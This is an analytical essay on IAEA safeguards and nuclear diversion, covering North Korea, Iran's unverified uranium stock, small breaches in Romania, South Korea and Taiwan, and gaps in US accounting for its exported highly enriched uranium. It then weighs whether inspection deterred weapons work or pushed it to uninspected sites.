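The Soviet Union supplied North Korea's first reactor, a small research reactor called the IRT, in the 1960s. It is at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, north of Pyongyang. North Korea accepted item-specific safeguards in July 1977. Inspectors applied them to the IRT and to a second, very low-power research installation at Yongbyon, according to the IAEA (2011).

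In 1979 North Korea began building another reactor there by itself. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* treats this as the start of a second, home-grown phase of the program. The new reactor produced only 5 megawatts of electricity, but it was well suited to making weapons plutonium. It ran on natural uranium and used graphite rather than the heavy water used at CIRUS and Dimona. North Korea had its own uranium and graphite, and Britain had openly described a similar design in the 1950s, so no exporter could attach conditions. The reactor started in 1986, and around 1987 North Korea began building a large plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, to separate the plutonium.

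North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for selling it power reactors. The Soviet Union never delivered the reactors. The treaty gives a new member 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took until April 1992. By then, its home-built reactor had run for six years without inspection.

### The plutonium that did not match

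North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, included about 90 grams of separated plutonium. North Korea said it had separated the plutonium in a single campaign in 1990 by reprocessing fuel from its home-built reactor, according to the IAEA's 1993 account of the dispute. From July 1992, inspectors could no longer reconcile that claim with their measurements.

Inspectors tested North Korea's account in two ways. First, they compared isotopes in the plutonium and the waste. These should match if both came from the same batch of fuel, but they did not. Second, they measured americium, which builds up as one plutonium isotope slowly decays. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. Dust from the plant pointed to several reprocessing campaigns over about three years.

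The inspectors had used tiny traces of material to show that North Korea had made a false declaration about events before they arrived. But they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

The IAEA expected to learn more from two sites that it believed held undeclared waste. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection of both, using a power that it already had before the Gulf War but had not used in Iraq. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. In April the IAEA's board reported to the UN Security Council that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

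North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and bargained over each visit for the next year. In March 1994 it blocked part of an inspection at the reprocessing plant. The IAEA reported that year that North Korea later allowed some of the blocked steps as "a special exception", citing developments in its talks with the United States.

That spring North Korea unloaded the home-built reactor's entire core, about 8,000 fuel rods. The way it did this destroyed evidence that could have shown whether this was the original core, as North Korea maintained, or whether it had secretly removed an earlier one for its plutonium.

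### The freeze and the expulsion

In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the home-built reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction. In return it would get fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less convenient for making weapons plutonium. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze. The 8,000 rods went into sealed canisters, where their plutonium, roughly 25 kg or three significant quantities, stayed for eight years. But the deal postponed the inspections that might have settled what happened before 1992.

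The freeze collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 about a secret enrichment program, which had received centrifuges from Khan's network in Pakistan. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. Later that year it said it had finished reprocessing the rods, and on 9 October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test.

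The inspectors had done what they could. North Korea acted openly, unlike Iraq in 1990, and governments had almost four years to respond between the expulsion of inspectors and the first nuclear test. They tried talks and pressure, but neither stopped the program.

The plutonium in the 2006 device most likely came from fuel rods that inspectors had counted and sealed, although some could have dated from before 1992. North Korea is therefore a serious counterexample to the idea that governments do not make bombs from inspected material, but not to the narrower claim about inspected material supplied by other countries, because North Korea had built the reactor and made the fuel itself.

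North Korea's use of inspected material for weapons, the most openly declared case, may not count as diversion, depending on the definition. The IAEA's narrow 2001 wording refers to an "undeclared removal", and North Korea announced what it was doing. Under the 2022 wording, the answer depends on whether the safeguards agreement still applied, and NPT members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty was valid.

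Nobody has shown that fuel or plutonium from the Soviet reactor went into weapons, but inspectors have been unable to check since 2002, and some of the Soviet fuel was highly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA, the comprehensive agreement of 1992 only suspended the 1977 agreement on this reactor for as long as the 1992 one was in force. North Korea therefore owes inspectors access to the reactor whether or not its withdrawal was valid. If it was valid, the 1977 agreement should have come back into force, and if it was not, the 1992 agreement still applies.

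Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and has not let them back. The IAEA now works mainly from satellite images. In August 2026 it identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. It compared satellite images with photographs that North Korea had published of a visit by its leader, Kim Jong Un, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in April that estimates put North Korea's arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" (Euronews, 2026). Images of buildings allow such estimates but cannot replace an account of the nuclear material in kilograms.

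### Three kinds of uranium in Iran

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. Its nuclear material includes material supplied from abroad and uranium it enriched itself, and inspectors have had very different access to each.

| Material | Source | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium | China, 1991 | None until Iran reported it in 2003 |
| Fuel for the Bushehr power reactor | Russia | Continuing in late 2026 |
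| About 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium | Enriched in Iran | Hardly any since June 2025 |

China sold Iran the natural uranium a year before joining the NPT. Iran's safeguards agreement required it to report the import, but it reported it only in February 2003. By then Iran had turned some of the uranium into metal, and it later admitted feeding a small amount into test centrifuges.

The shipment was far too small for a bomb. Even if all 1.8 tonnes was uranium, it contained at most 13 kg of uranium-235, about a sixth of a significant quantity. It was useful to Iran because engineers could practice conversion and enrichment with material that inspectors did not know existed. Iran clearly broke its duty to report the uranium. Calling this diversion as well would require showing that the experiments served a weapons program, because a state under comprehensive safeguards may enrich uranium for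 peaceful purposes if it declares the work.

### Bushehr

Russia completed the 1,000-megawatt power reactor at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, and supplies its fuel. Under a 2005 agreement, Iran must send the spent fuel back to Russia once it has cooled. A reactor of this size makes roughly 200 kg of plutonium a year, many times what CIRUS or Dimona could produce. Returning the spent fuel would remove that plutonium from Iran, which inspection alone cannot do.

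At least some of the spent fuel from Bushehr, which began operating in 2011, is still in Iran. In October 2026, Grossi said he expected spent fuel to move to a new dry storage facility early in 2027. The IAEA plans to check it before the move, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). A new storage facility would make little sense if all the fuel were about to leave, so a full return to Russia does not seem imminent.

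Inspectors still visit the Bushehr plant. They were there on 1–3 June 2026, weeks after Iran reported the latest of several attacks on the site. One of the attacks damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. Bushehr was the only place in Iran they inspected in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

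Inspection is only one reason for Bushehr's clean record. Iran also depends on Russia for the fuel and has no known plant that could separate plutonium on a useful scale. India's Tarapur reactors were a similar case.

Some smaller foreign supplies are no longer under regular inspection. The United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor, and China supplied a miniature reactor at Isfahan that uses about 1 kg of HEU. The June 2025 strikes hit neither reactor, but inspectors had no access to any declared site except Bushehr in the months covered by the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board dated 4 June. These reactors hold little material compared with Iran's own stock, but they show that inspectors can also lose access to supplied items when a government limits inspections for other reasons.

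### The stock Iran enriched itself

Iran's centrifuge program grew out of designs and parts from Khan's network. Some of the raw uranium was also foreign, including ore concentrate from South Africa. But Iran did the enrichment itself, and inspectors counted the enriched uranium because the NPT required it, not at a supplier's request.

The IAEA's last estimate is for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The table covers uranium held as gas for centrifuges, and another 834.4 kg was in other forms. The last column is calculated from the first two.

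| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past output. The total is a little over ten significant quantities, which is consistent with the estimate in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* that the material would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

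The further enrichment would be quick because the early stages take most of the work. By the industry's standard formula, making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium takes about 190 units of effort from natural uranium, but about 2 from 60% enriched uranium if the waste is left at 20%. A small hidden plant would be enough. The IAEA cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has for such a plant, because it has not had access to the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021.

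### How the inspectors lost access

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the strikes began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board asked, by resolution, for regular reports on the stock. American and Israeli forces attacked again from 28 February 2026.

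On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained to the IAEA board that the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of the HEU for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record of where material is, kept through seals, cameras and visits. The gap was far longer than the one month within which the IAEA aims to detect diversion of HEU.

Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next morning, when the bombing began. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats think the plant is inside the tunnels at Isfahan, where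 Iran also stored some of its 60% uranium.

The IAEA knows so little partly because in February 2021 Iran stopped applying a rule that requires states to describe a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran prefers the older rule, which normally requires the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The IAEA says Iran had no right to switch back.

Iran blames the attacks for the inspectors' loss of access. Its ambassador to the IAEA told the board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran also has a reasonable security concern, because a precise list of what survived, and where, would help anyone planning another strike. But Grossi sees no technical obstacle to visits, and Iran has refused requests that carried no physical risk.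 In February 2026 the IAEA offered to review the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, but nine months later Iran was still withholding the plans, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026).

President Masoud Pezeshkian probably gave the better explanation in September, when he said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran can now use the uncertainty about the uranium as leverage in negotiations.

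### Unverified or diverted?

No public evidence shows that Iran has diverted the 60% uranium. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion. In September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations.

Limited evidence suggests that most of the uranium has stayed where it was. In February 2026, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it was intact. Grossi said in March that the Isfahan tunnels held a significant share. Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) reports that he told a Russian state news agency in July that the stock was still at Iran's nuclear facilities. These beliefs are based on satellite images and intelligence, and nobody has weighed the uranium to check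 them.

Two facts are more worrying. As the 2025 strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had "already adopted special measures" to protect its equipment and materials and would explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Satellite images later showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. A government preparing to build a bomb might behave this way, but so might one trying to protect its uranium from bombing. Iraq moved its inspected fuel during the Gulf War, and inspectors later found all of it.

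Even if inspectors return, they may be unable to rule out that Iran has kept enough uranium for a weapon. One significant quantity is only about 42 kg of the 60% material, less than a tenth of the stock. If the bombing buried or scattered some of the uranium, inspectors could recover nine-tenths of the stock and still leave that much unaccounted for.

Iran could also withdraw from the NPT, as North Korea did, by giving three months' notice. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026. They were still debating the idea in November. If Iran withdrew, the IAEA would lose its main legal claim to inspect the uranium that Iran enriched itself. But Russia, as an NPT member, could still export fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor only under IAEA safeguards.

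## Small breaches and gaps in suppliers' accounts

Nobody has shown that a government built a weapon from supplied material while inspectors were counting it. How much this proves depends on how likely anyone was to notice a diversion. Small breaches at supplied research reactors in Romania, South Korea and Taiwan, along with US records of its own exports, give some idea of how likely detection was.

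### Romania

Romania separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, without telling the IAEA. The amount was 1/80,000 of a significant quantity. The agency learned of the work in April 1992, when the government that replaced Ceaușescu's reported it and asked for a special inspection. The IAEA's board thanked Romania for coming forward and reported the breach to the UN Security Council for information only, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992).

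The IAEA's letter to the United Nations does not name the reactor that made the plutonium. *Romania and weapons of mass destruction*, on Fandom's Military Wiki, cites a 1992 trade-press article that identified it as a TRIGA, an American type of research reactor. Romania had one at Pitești, which started in November 1979 as a joint project with the United States, according to *The history and perspective of Romania-USA cooperation*. If the article was right, Romania misused an American-supplied reactor, and inspectors did not find out for more than six years.

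The United States had already stopped sending HEU to the Pitești reactor in the late 1980s because it suspected Romania might use the uranium for weapons, according to FAS's *Romania Special Weapons*, which also describes a covert weapons program under Ceaușescu. In June 1990, half a year after his fall, the IAEA's board approved a new American shipment of about 37 kg of uranium. IAEA's *Letter Constituting a Third Supply Agreement* gives its enrichment as under 20%, so the shipment held at most a tenth of a significant quantity.

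### South Korea

Inspectors found the South Korean breach themselves, but it took them 15 years. In 1981, scientists in Seoul put a small assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium into a TRIGA reactor for 82 days. In April and May 1982, they dissolved it in a hot cell, a shielded room where operators work with robotic arms, to separate the plutonium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) puts the plutonium in the assembly at about 0.7 grams, or 1/11,000 of a significant quantity. South Korea thought the final solution contained less than 40 milligrams.

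The reactor was under inspection, and South Korea's reports about the assembly were false. On 31 May 1982, South Korea listed the assembly as still in the reactor. In September 1983, it wrote the assembly off as discarded fuel that had never been irradiated.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1997 | IAEA samples from the hot cell show two particles containing plutonium |
| December 1999 | The IAEA asks South Korea, which admits nothing |
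| October 2003 | Further samples confirm the finding |
| March 2004 | South Korea admits the experiment, a month after its Additional Protocol takes effect |

The agency had been slow partly because sampling in hot cells was new in 1997 and it did not fully trust the result. In August 2004 South Korea also admitted that scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich uranium. They made only 200 milligrams, enriched to 10% on average and 77% at most. South Korea had twice refused to let the IAEA visit the laser center.

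South Korea said its scientists had acted out of curiosity and without the government's knowledge. The quantities fit that explanation, but the country had also run a weapons program, which it gave up under American pressure in the 1970s, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. South Korea told reporters that it had "lost" some of the material from the 1982 experiment (AP's *1982 EXPERIMENT S. Korea tells of extracted plutonium*).

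South Korea's plutonium work may have been diversion even under the IAEA's narrow 2001 definition. The plutonium came from an assembly that South Korea had declared, and in 1987 South Korea moved the plutonium solution from Seoul to another city without recording it. The claim that nobody diverted inspected material therefore holds only for amounts large enough to matter for a weapon.

The IAEA's board expressed serious concern about South Korea's breach but made no formal finding of non-compliance. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, calls the breach a clear case of non-compliance. He thinks politics played a large part in the board's decision, because South Korea was then taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons. The board was equally lenient in 2005 with Egypt, which had failed to declare imported fuel rods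 enriched to 10% and had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium without reporting it. Goldschmidt saw no sign of military involvement in either country, but a count based only on the board's formal findings would still leave out breaches like these.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's breach was potentially far more serious. According to FAS, Canada supplied Taiwan with a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor of the same model as CIRUS, and Taiwan's reactor ran from April 1973 until 1988. It gave Taiwan a good source of plutonium, but Taiwan lacked a plant that could separate the plutonium on a useful scale.

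In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan was running its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device after about five years. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel, but Taiwan broke the promise, according to the Taipei Times (1999). A Taiwanese official later maintained that the laboratory in question could produce only about 15 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate Taiwan would have needed more than 500 years to make a significant quantity.

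Taiwan was also building a larger plant. The Los Angeles Times reported in March 1988 that Taiwan had stopped work on this secret installation, which could have extracted plutonium from spent fuel. The United States had learned of it from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant who defected in January 1988 (Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*). Under American pressure, Taiwan shut down the Canadian reactor and gave up its heavy water.

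The reactor was under safeguards throughout. But according to Barnes & Noble's summary, a later book on the program treats the reactor as the program's central feature and says that Taiwan wanted to shorten the time it would need to build weapons if it ever decided to. Such a plan does not require diversion until the last moment, so inspectors could have found all the fuel in place every year until then.

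Taiwan was also unusually easy to watch. The National Security Archive notes that West German diplomats and members of Taiwan's elite passed on information about its nuclear plans, and that the United States had much more influence over Taiwan, a dependent ally, than it would have had over an adversary. In a more closed country, an informant might have been harder to recruit, and the pressure that followed might have failed.

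### What the United States knew about its own exports

In 1992 the US Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find out within 90 days where exported American HEU was and how it had been used. The NRC verified the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg, or about 7%, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The American estimates matched the foreign figures in 22 cases and differed in six. In eight more cases the partner did not answer in time. The NRC said it was working on the differences, but it never published a follow-up.

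Uranium can be unverified without being missing. Officials told GAO that more than 10,000 kg was probably in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan, and that another 2,000 kg was mostly in the European Union. Diversion is unlikely in these places, and France had its own supply of weapons material. But the rest of the HEU was also enough for many bombs, and American officials could not say exactly where it was.

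In 2011 the United States had 27 nuclear cooperation agreements in force. Nearly all let it ask for an inventory, but it compared records every year with only five partners, and only one of those gave figures for each facility. Its annual report on material in Japan was 69 pages long, while the one on the European Union was a single page that gave one total for 27 countries. Australia, by contrast, compared records every year with every country that held its uranium.

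The Department of Energy, the State Department and the NRC rejected most of the audit's recommendations, mainly because the IAEA already inspected the material. They also considered annual comparisons with every partner impractical and unnecessary, and the Department of Energy and the NRC expected them to be costly. Partners might also have demanded the same in return, which would have required the United States to report on hundreds of its own facilities that held Australian material.

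That argument works well for countries under comprehensive safeguards, because if inspectors can account for all the uranium in a country, they have accounted for the American part too. GAO replied that the IAEA does not record which supplier's conditions apply to which material, and keeps its figures confidential. The United States therefore could not check whether a partner was asking for its consent before reprocessing American fuel or sending it to another country. Norway had lost track of its heavy water in this way, although uranium would have been harder to move unnoticed because inspectors count it.

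The US Department of Energy eventually finished an inventory of American HEU abroad in June 2013, which came to more than 13,000 kg. Officials also established that a British plant at Dounreay had diluted 1,240 kg of American HEU to low enrichment, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. The explanation was innocent, but the United States took more than a decade to confirm it.

A second audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), found that American teams had not visited 11 unnamed foreign sites for at least 20 years. These sites held 2,261 kg of fresh American HEU and 1,327 kg of irradiated HEU. The teams' visits were meant to check guards, fences and alarms, so the gap mattered more for theft than for diversion by a government. IAEA inspectors may still have been counting the uranium regularly.

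The Department of Energy agreed that it should visit such sites but considered the recommendation already fulfilled. It said political difficulties had delayed or prevented some visits. GAO replied that it was unclear whether the department had even asked to visit all 11. The table shows what has changed since the two audits.

| Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| List American HEU abroad | Done in June 2013 |
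| List plutonium covered by American agreements | Begun by June 2017 and expected to take years |
| Get annual figures for each facility | Not done as of September 2016 |
| Negotiate a right to check security on site | Not done, because the State Department thought partners would refuse |
| Visit the neglected sites | Officially closed as done |

The last entry is doubtful because GAO justifies closing the recommendation by citing work that the Department of Energy had completed by September 2014, a year before the audit that identified the problem. The public record also does not show that anyone has since visited the 11 sites.

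### Measurement gaps at plutonium plants

Inspectors can count fuel elements, but they have to measure the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because it is dissolved in acid and flows through tanks and pipes. No measurement is exact, and some of the plutonium sticks to equipment or leaves with the waste. The accounts therefore almost never balance, even when no one has diverted any plutonium.

Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai, which handled spent fuel made from American uranium, shows how large the difference can become. In January 2003 the Japanese government said that the plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, out of about 6,900 kg. It attributed most of the difference to plutonium that had decayed or gone into the waste, and in April it reduced the figure to 59 kg, which is still more than seven significant quantities. Nobody has shown that any of it was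 diverted, and poor estimates of what was in the spent fuel are a more likely explanation.

The IAEA's glossary puts the expected measurement error at a reprocessing plant at about 1% of the plutonium that passes through. The table shows the effect of this error if inspectors rely on one material balance a year and accept a false alarm in one year out of 20. It assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

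| Plutonium per year | Typical error | Chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 276 kg (Tokai's average) | 2.8 kg | 90% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 26% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 6% |

At the largest plant, inspectors would raise the alarm hardly more often after a real loss than when nothing was missing. The IAEA knows this, so it supplements the accounts at such plants with cameras, continuous monitoring and more frequent balances. The real odds of detection are better than those in the table, but they depend on equipment that detects unusual activity rather than on measurements of the plutonium.

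### How much a clean record proves

If inspectors detect each diversion with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they will miss all k diversions is (1−p)^k.

| Chance of detecting each diversion | One goes unseen | Two go unseen | Five go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 17% |

A clean record rules out all but the occasional diversion if inspectors are good at detecting them. If inspectors detect only three in ten diversions, the record would still be clean about half the time after two diversions.

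The formula probably overstates how strongly a clean record suggests that no diversion occurred, because detections are not independent. Governments that exploited the same weakness, such as the early neglect of heavy water, would all have escaped detection. In the extreme case, the chance that five diversions all go undetected is the same as the chance that one does.

The result also depends on how likely diversion seemed beforehand. For a country that seemed 10% likely to have diverted material once, a clean record lowers the probability to about 1% if inspectors detect nine diversions in ten, but only to about 7% if they detect three in ten.

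It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. Inspectors missed the Romanian experiment and Iraq's 2.7 grams of plutonium, and they found South Korea's experiment only after 15 years. That suggests a low figure for laboratory work, though inspectors never set out to catch milligrams. A bomb's worth of fuel elements, such as Iraq planned to take in 1990, is much harder to hide from the next inspection. A figure of 90% seems reasonable for fuel that inspectors can count, but it could be much lower for large reprocessing plants.

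### Evidence from outside the inspections

The best additional evidence is that no country's nuclear weapons have to be explained by a hidden diversion. Every country that has built them since the 1960s, from Israel to North Korea, had a source of bomb material that did not depend on inspected supplies. South Africa, which made six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991, had its own enrichment plant.

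Insiders who broke with their governments, including Chang in Taiwan, Vanunu in Israel and Kamel in Iraq, also knew things that inspectors did not. None of them is known to have revealed a completed diversion of a bomb's worth of inspected supplies. A senior insider would probably have known about such a diversion, and foreign intelligence services would have been eager to hear of it.

Some governments, including Iraq and Romania, have opened their records. The known misuse of inspected reactors in those two countries involved grams of plutonium or less. Libya admitted a secret weapons program in December 2003 and then gave inspectors more access than its agreements required, according to Goldschmidt.

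These countries opened up after a defeat, a revolution or a deal, so they are not a random sample. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have never given outsiders comparable access. This kind of evidence is also much more likely to reveal an arsenal than a small reserve of material. A government could have taken a few kilograms from a large plant, told very few people and never built a weapon, without inspectors or anyone else noticing.

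## Did safeguards prevent diversion or push it elsewhere?

Most governments that wanted nuclear weapons got their bomb material some other way than by diverting foreign supplies under inspection. They may have feared the inspectors or had a better source. Comparing the cases helps distinguish these motives. Political scientists have also tested whether civilian nuclear aid makes weapons programs more likely, which is a separate question from whether the aid was diverted.

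### The cases side by side

In the last column, "finding" means that the IAEA's board found a country in breach of its safeguards agreement. The year is when the case reached the UN Security Council.

| Country | Foreign supplies | Control | Route taken | How it came out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Canadian reactor, US heavy water | Promise only | Plutonium from the supplied reactor | India's test, 1974 | Nuclear weapons |
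| Israel | French reactor, Norwegian heavy water | Promise, one visit | Plutonium from the supplied reactor | US intelligence, 1960 | Nuclear weapons, unacknowledged |
| Pakistan | Canadian power reactor | Item-specific | Centrifuges from stolen designs | Suspicious purchases, 1978 | Nuclear weapons |
| Iraq | French and Soviet reactors and HEU | Comprehensive | Secret enrichment, then a plan to seize the HEU | Postwar inspections, 1991; Iraq's admission, 1995 | No weapon; finding, 1991 |
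| Romania | Research reactor, probably American | Comprehensive | Secret separation of 0.1 g of plutonium | New government's report, 1992 | No weapon; finding, 1992 |
| North Korea | Soviet research reactor | Item-specific, later comprehensive | Plutonium from a home-built reactor | IAEA samples, 1992 | Nuclear weapons; finding, 1993 |
| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design from Khan's network | Comprehensive, but Libya hid the goods | Secret enrichment | Libya's admission, 2003 | No weapon; finding, 2004 |
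| Iran | Chinese uranium, Russian power reactor, Khan's centrifuge designs | Comprehensive | Its own enrichment, at first secret | Iranian exiles, 2002 | HEU unverified since 2025; finding, 2006 |
| Syria | North Korean help with a reactor | Comprehensive, but Syria hid the reactor | Secret reactor | Israeli bombing, 2007 | No weapon; finding, 2011 |
| South Korea | American research reactor | Comprehensive | Secret work with 0.7 g of plutonium | IAEA samples, 1997 | No weapon; no finding |
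| Taiwan | Canadian research reactor | Inspection | Secret reprocessing plant | CIA informant, 1988 | No weapon; no finding |

India and Israel had promised peaceful use but faced no effective inspection, and they used their supplies to make plutonium for bombs. Pakistan and North Korea, whose foreign reactors were under inspection, made their bomb material elsewhere. Routine inspection revealed the breach in only two of the 11 countries, North Korea and South Korea.

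Libya had joined the NPT, but from 1997 it secretly received enrichment technology and a weapon design from Pakistan, according to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009). It never got a working enrichment plant. The IAEA's board reported Libya to the Security Council for information only, because Libya had come forward itself.

Syria secretly built a reactor near Dair Alzour, in its eastern desert, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, but in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely had been one. The IAEA's board made another finding against Iran on 12 June 2025.

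In five of the six countries, all except Romania, the main offense was work at hidden sites or with undeclared material. The rules partly produce this pattern, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that inspection pushes governments into secret work. Secret work with nuclear material is a breach only for a state under comprehensive safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never accepted those, so their uninspected plants led to no finding of a breach, even though all three built arsenals.

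### Three explanations

One explanation for the clean record of inspected supplies is that inspection deters diversion. If so, a government that wants a bomb would avoid an inspected source even when it is the quickest one available. Some governments would give up on weapons altogether, and others would be tempted to divert material when inspections or penalties weaken.

Another possibility is that only governments with no interest in a bomb accept inspection. If so, inspected countries would have no weapons programs, and removing the inspectors would change little.

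Inspection may also push the effort elsewhere. If it does, we would expect to find no diversion at inspected sites but secret work at others, and to see governments accept extra cost or delay to get material that nobody checks.

Safeguards that push weapons work elsewhere still partly deter it, because a government moves the work only to avoid being caught at the inspected site. A clean record at one reactor therefore doesn't show whether safeguards prevented diversion or displaced it. To tell, we need to know whether the government stopped seeking a weapon or kept seeking one without using that reactor.

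Most of the clean record is probably due to the fact that most customers never tried to build a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Some, such as Japan and the two Germanys, faced serious threats, but many also had a powerful ally. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, credits both treaties and American security commitments to allies with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. An ally under American protection has less need for a bomb and less reason to object to inspectors, so its good behavior is weak evidence that inspections prevent diversion.

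But selection cannot explain every case. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria all joined the NPT and had secret nuclear programs. Pakistan decided to seek a bomb the same year its inspected reactor at Karachi began regular operation.

### Inspected and uninspected sites in the same country

Comparing two sites within one country avoids much of the selection problem, because the same government, with the same ambitions, decides what to do at both. Pakistan has the best pair of sites to compare. It had spent fuel at Karachi and an uninspected reprocessing plant near Rawalpindi, but nobody has shown that it ever reprocessed the Karachi fuel there. Instead, it built the uninspected Khushab reactor, which did not start until 1998.

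Canada had cut off the Karachi reactor in 1976, so Pakistan had no Canadian supplies left to protect. But it could still lose American aid, and Washington would have found a proven diversion much harder to overlook than purchases of centrifuge parts. This suggests that safeguards deterred diversion at Karachi. However, Pakistan's centrifuges were producing enough highly enriched uranium for weapons by the mid-1980s, so it had less reason to divert the inspected plutonium.

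India is a weaker test because CIRUS started more than a decade before the first inspected reactor in Rajasthan and could supply a small test program by itself. The pairs of reactors in Israel and North Korea are even weaker tests because the inspected research reactor in each country was a poor source of plutonium.

Inspectors followed the same schedule in Iraq in 1990, when the country planned to seize its HEU, as in earlier years, when it left the fuel alone. The difference in 1990 was that Iraq had little left to lose and was closer to a usable weapon design.

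Together, these cases support displacement more than selection. They also suggest that inspection had some effect at the sites it covered, but none shows a government giving up the bomb because of inspectors.

### What the detour cost

Israel paid extra for heavy water with looser controls. At 1955 prices, 20 tonnes from Norway would have cost about $3 million more than the same amount from the United States. That was a small expense compared with the benefit of avoiding inspectors at the reactor that made plutonium for Israel's bombs.

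Iraq's attempt to make its own HEU cost much more. Kroenig lists centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods among the techniques that Iraq tried without success before it settled on electromagnetic separation. After a decade and more than $1 billion, Iraq had produced virtually no HEU, although it already had about a bomb's worth under inspection at Tuwaitha. The delay mattered because the Gulf War came before the effort could succeed.

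Pakistan took about 13 years from deciding to seek a bomb to producing enough HEU for one. Safeguards don't account for all of that time, because Pakistan had no large reprocessing plant and using the Karachi reactor's plutonium would also have taken years. India, which had an uninspected reactor from 1960, waited 14 years before its test, partly for political reasons. The dates therefore show that the substitute routes were slow, but not how much faster an uninspected import would have been.

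Displacement can also make weapons programs harder for outsiders to monitor, because secret programs are harder to watch. Iraq was already working on enrichment in 1983. That year the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and, according to Miller, judged that a weapons capability by the 1990s would depend critically on the foreign supply of a reactor.

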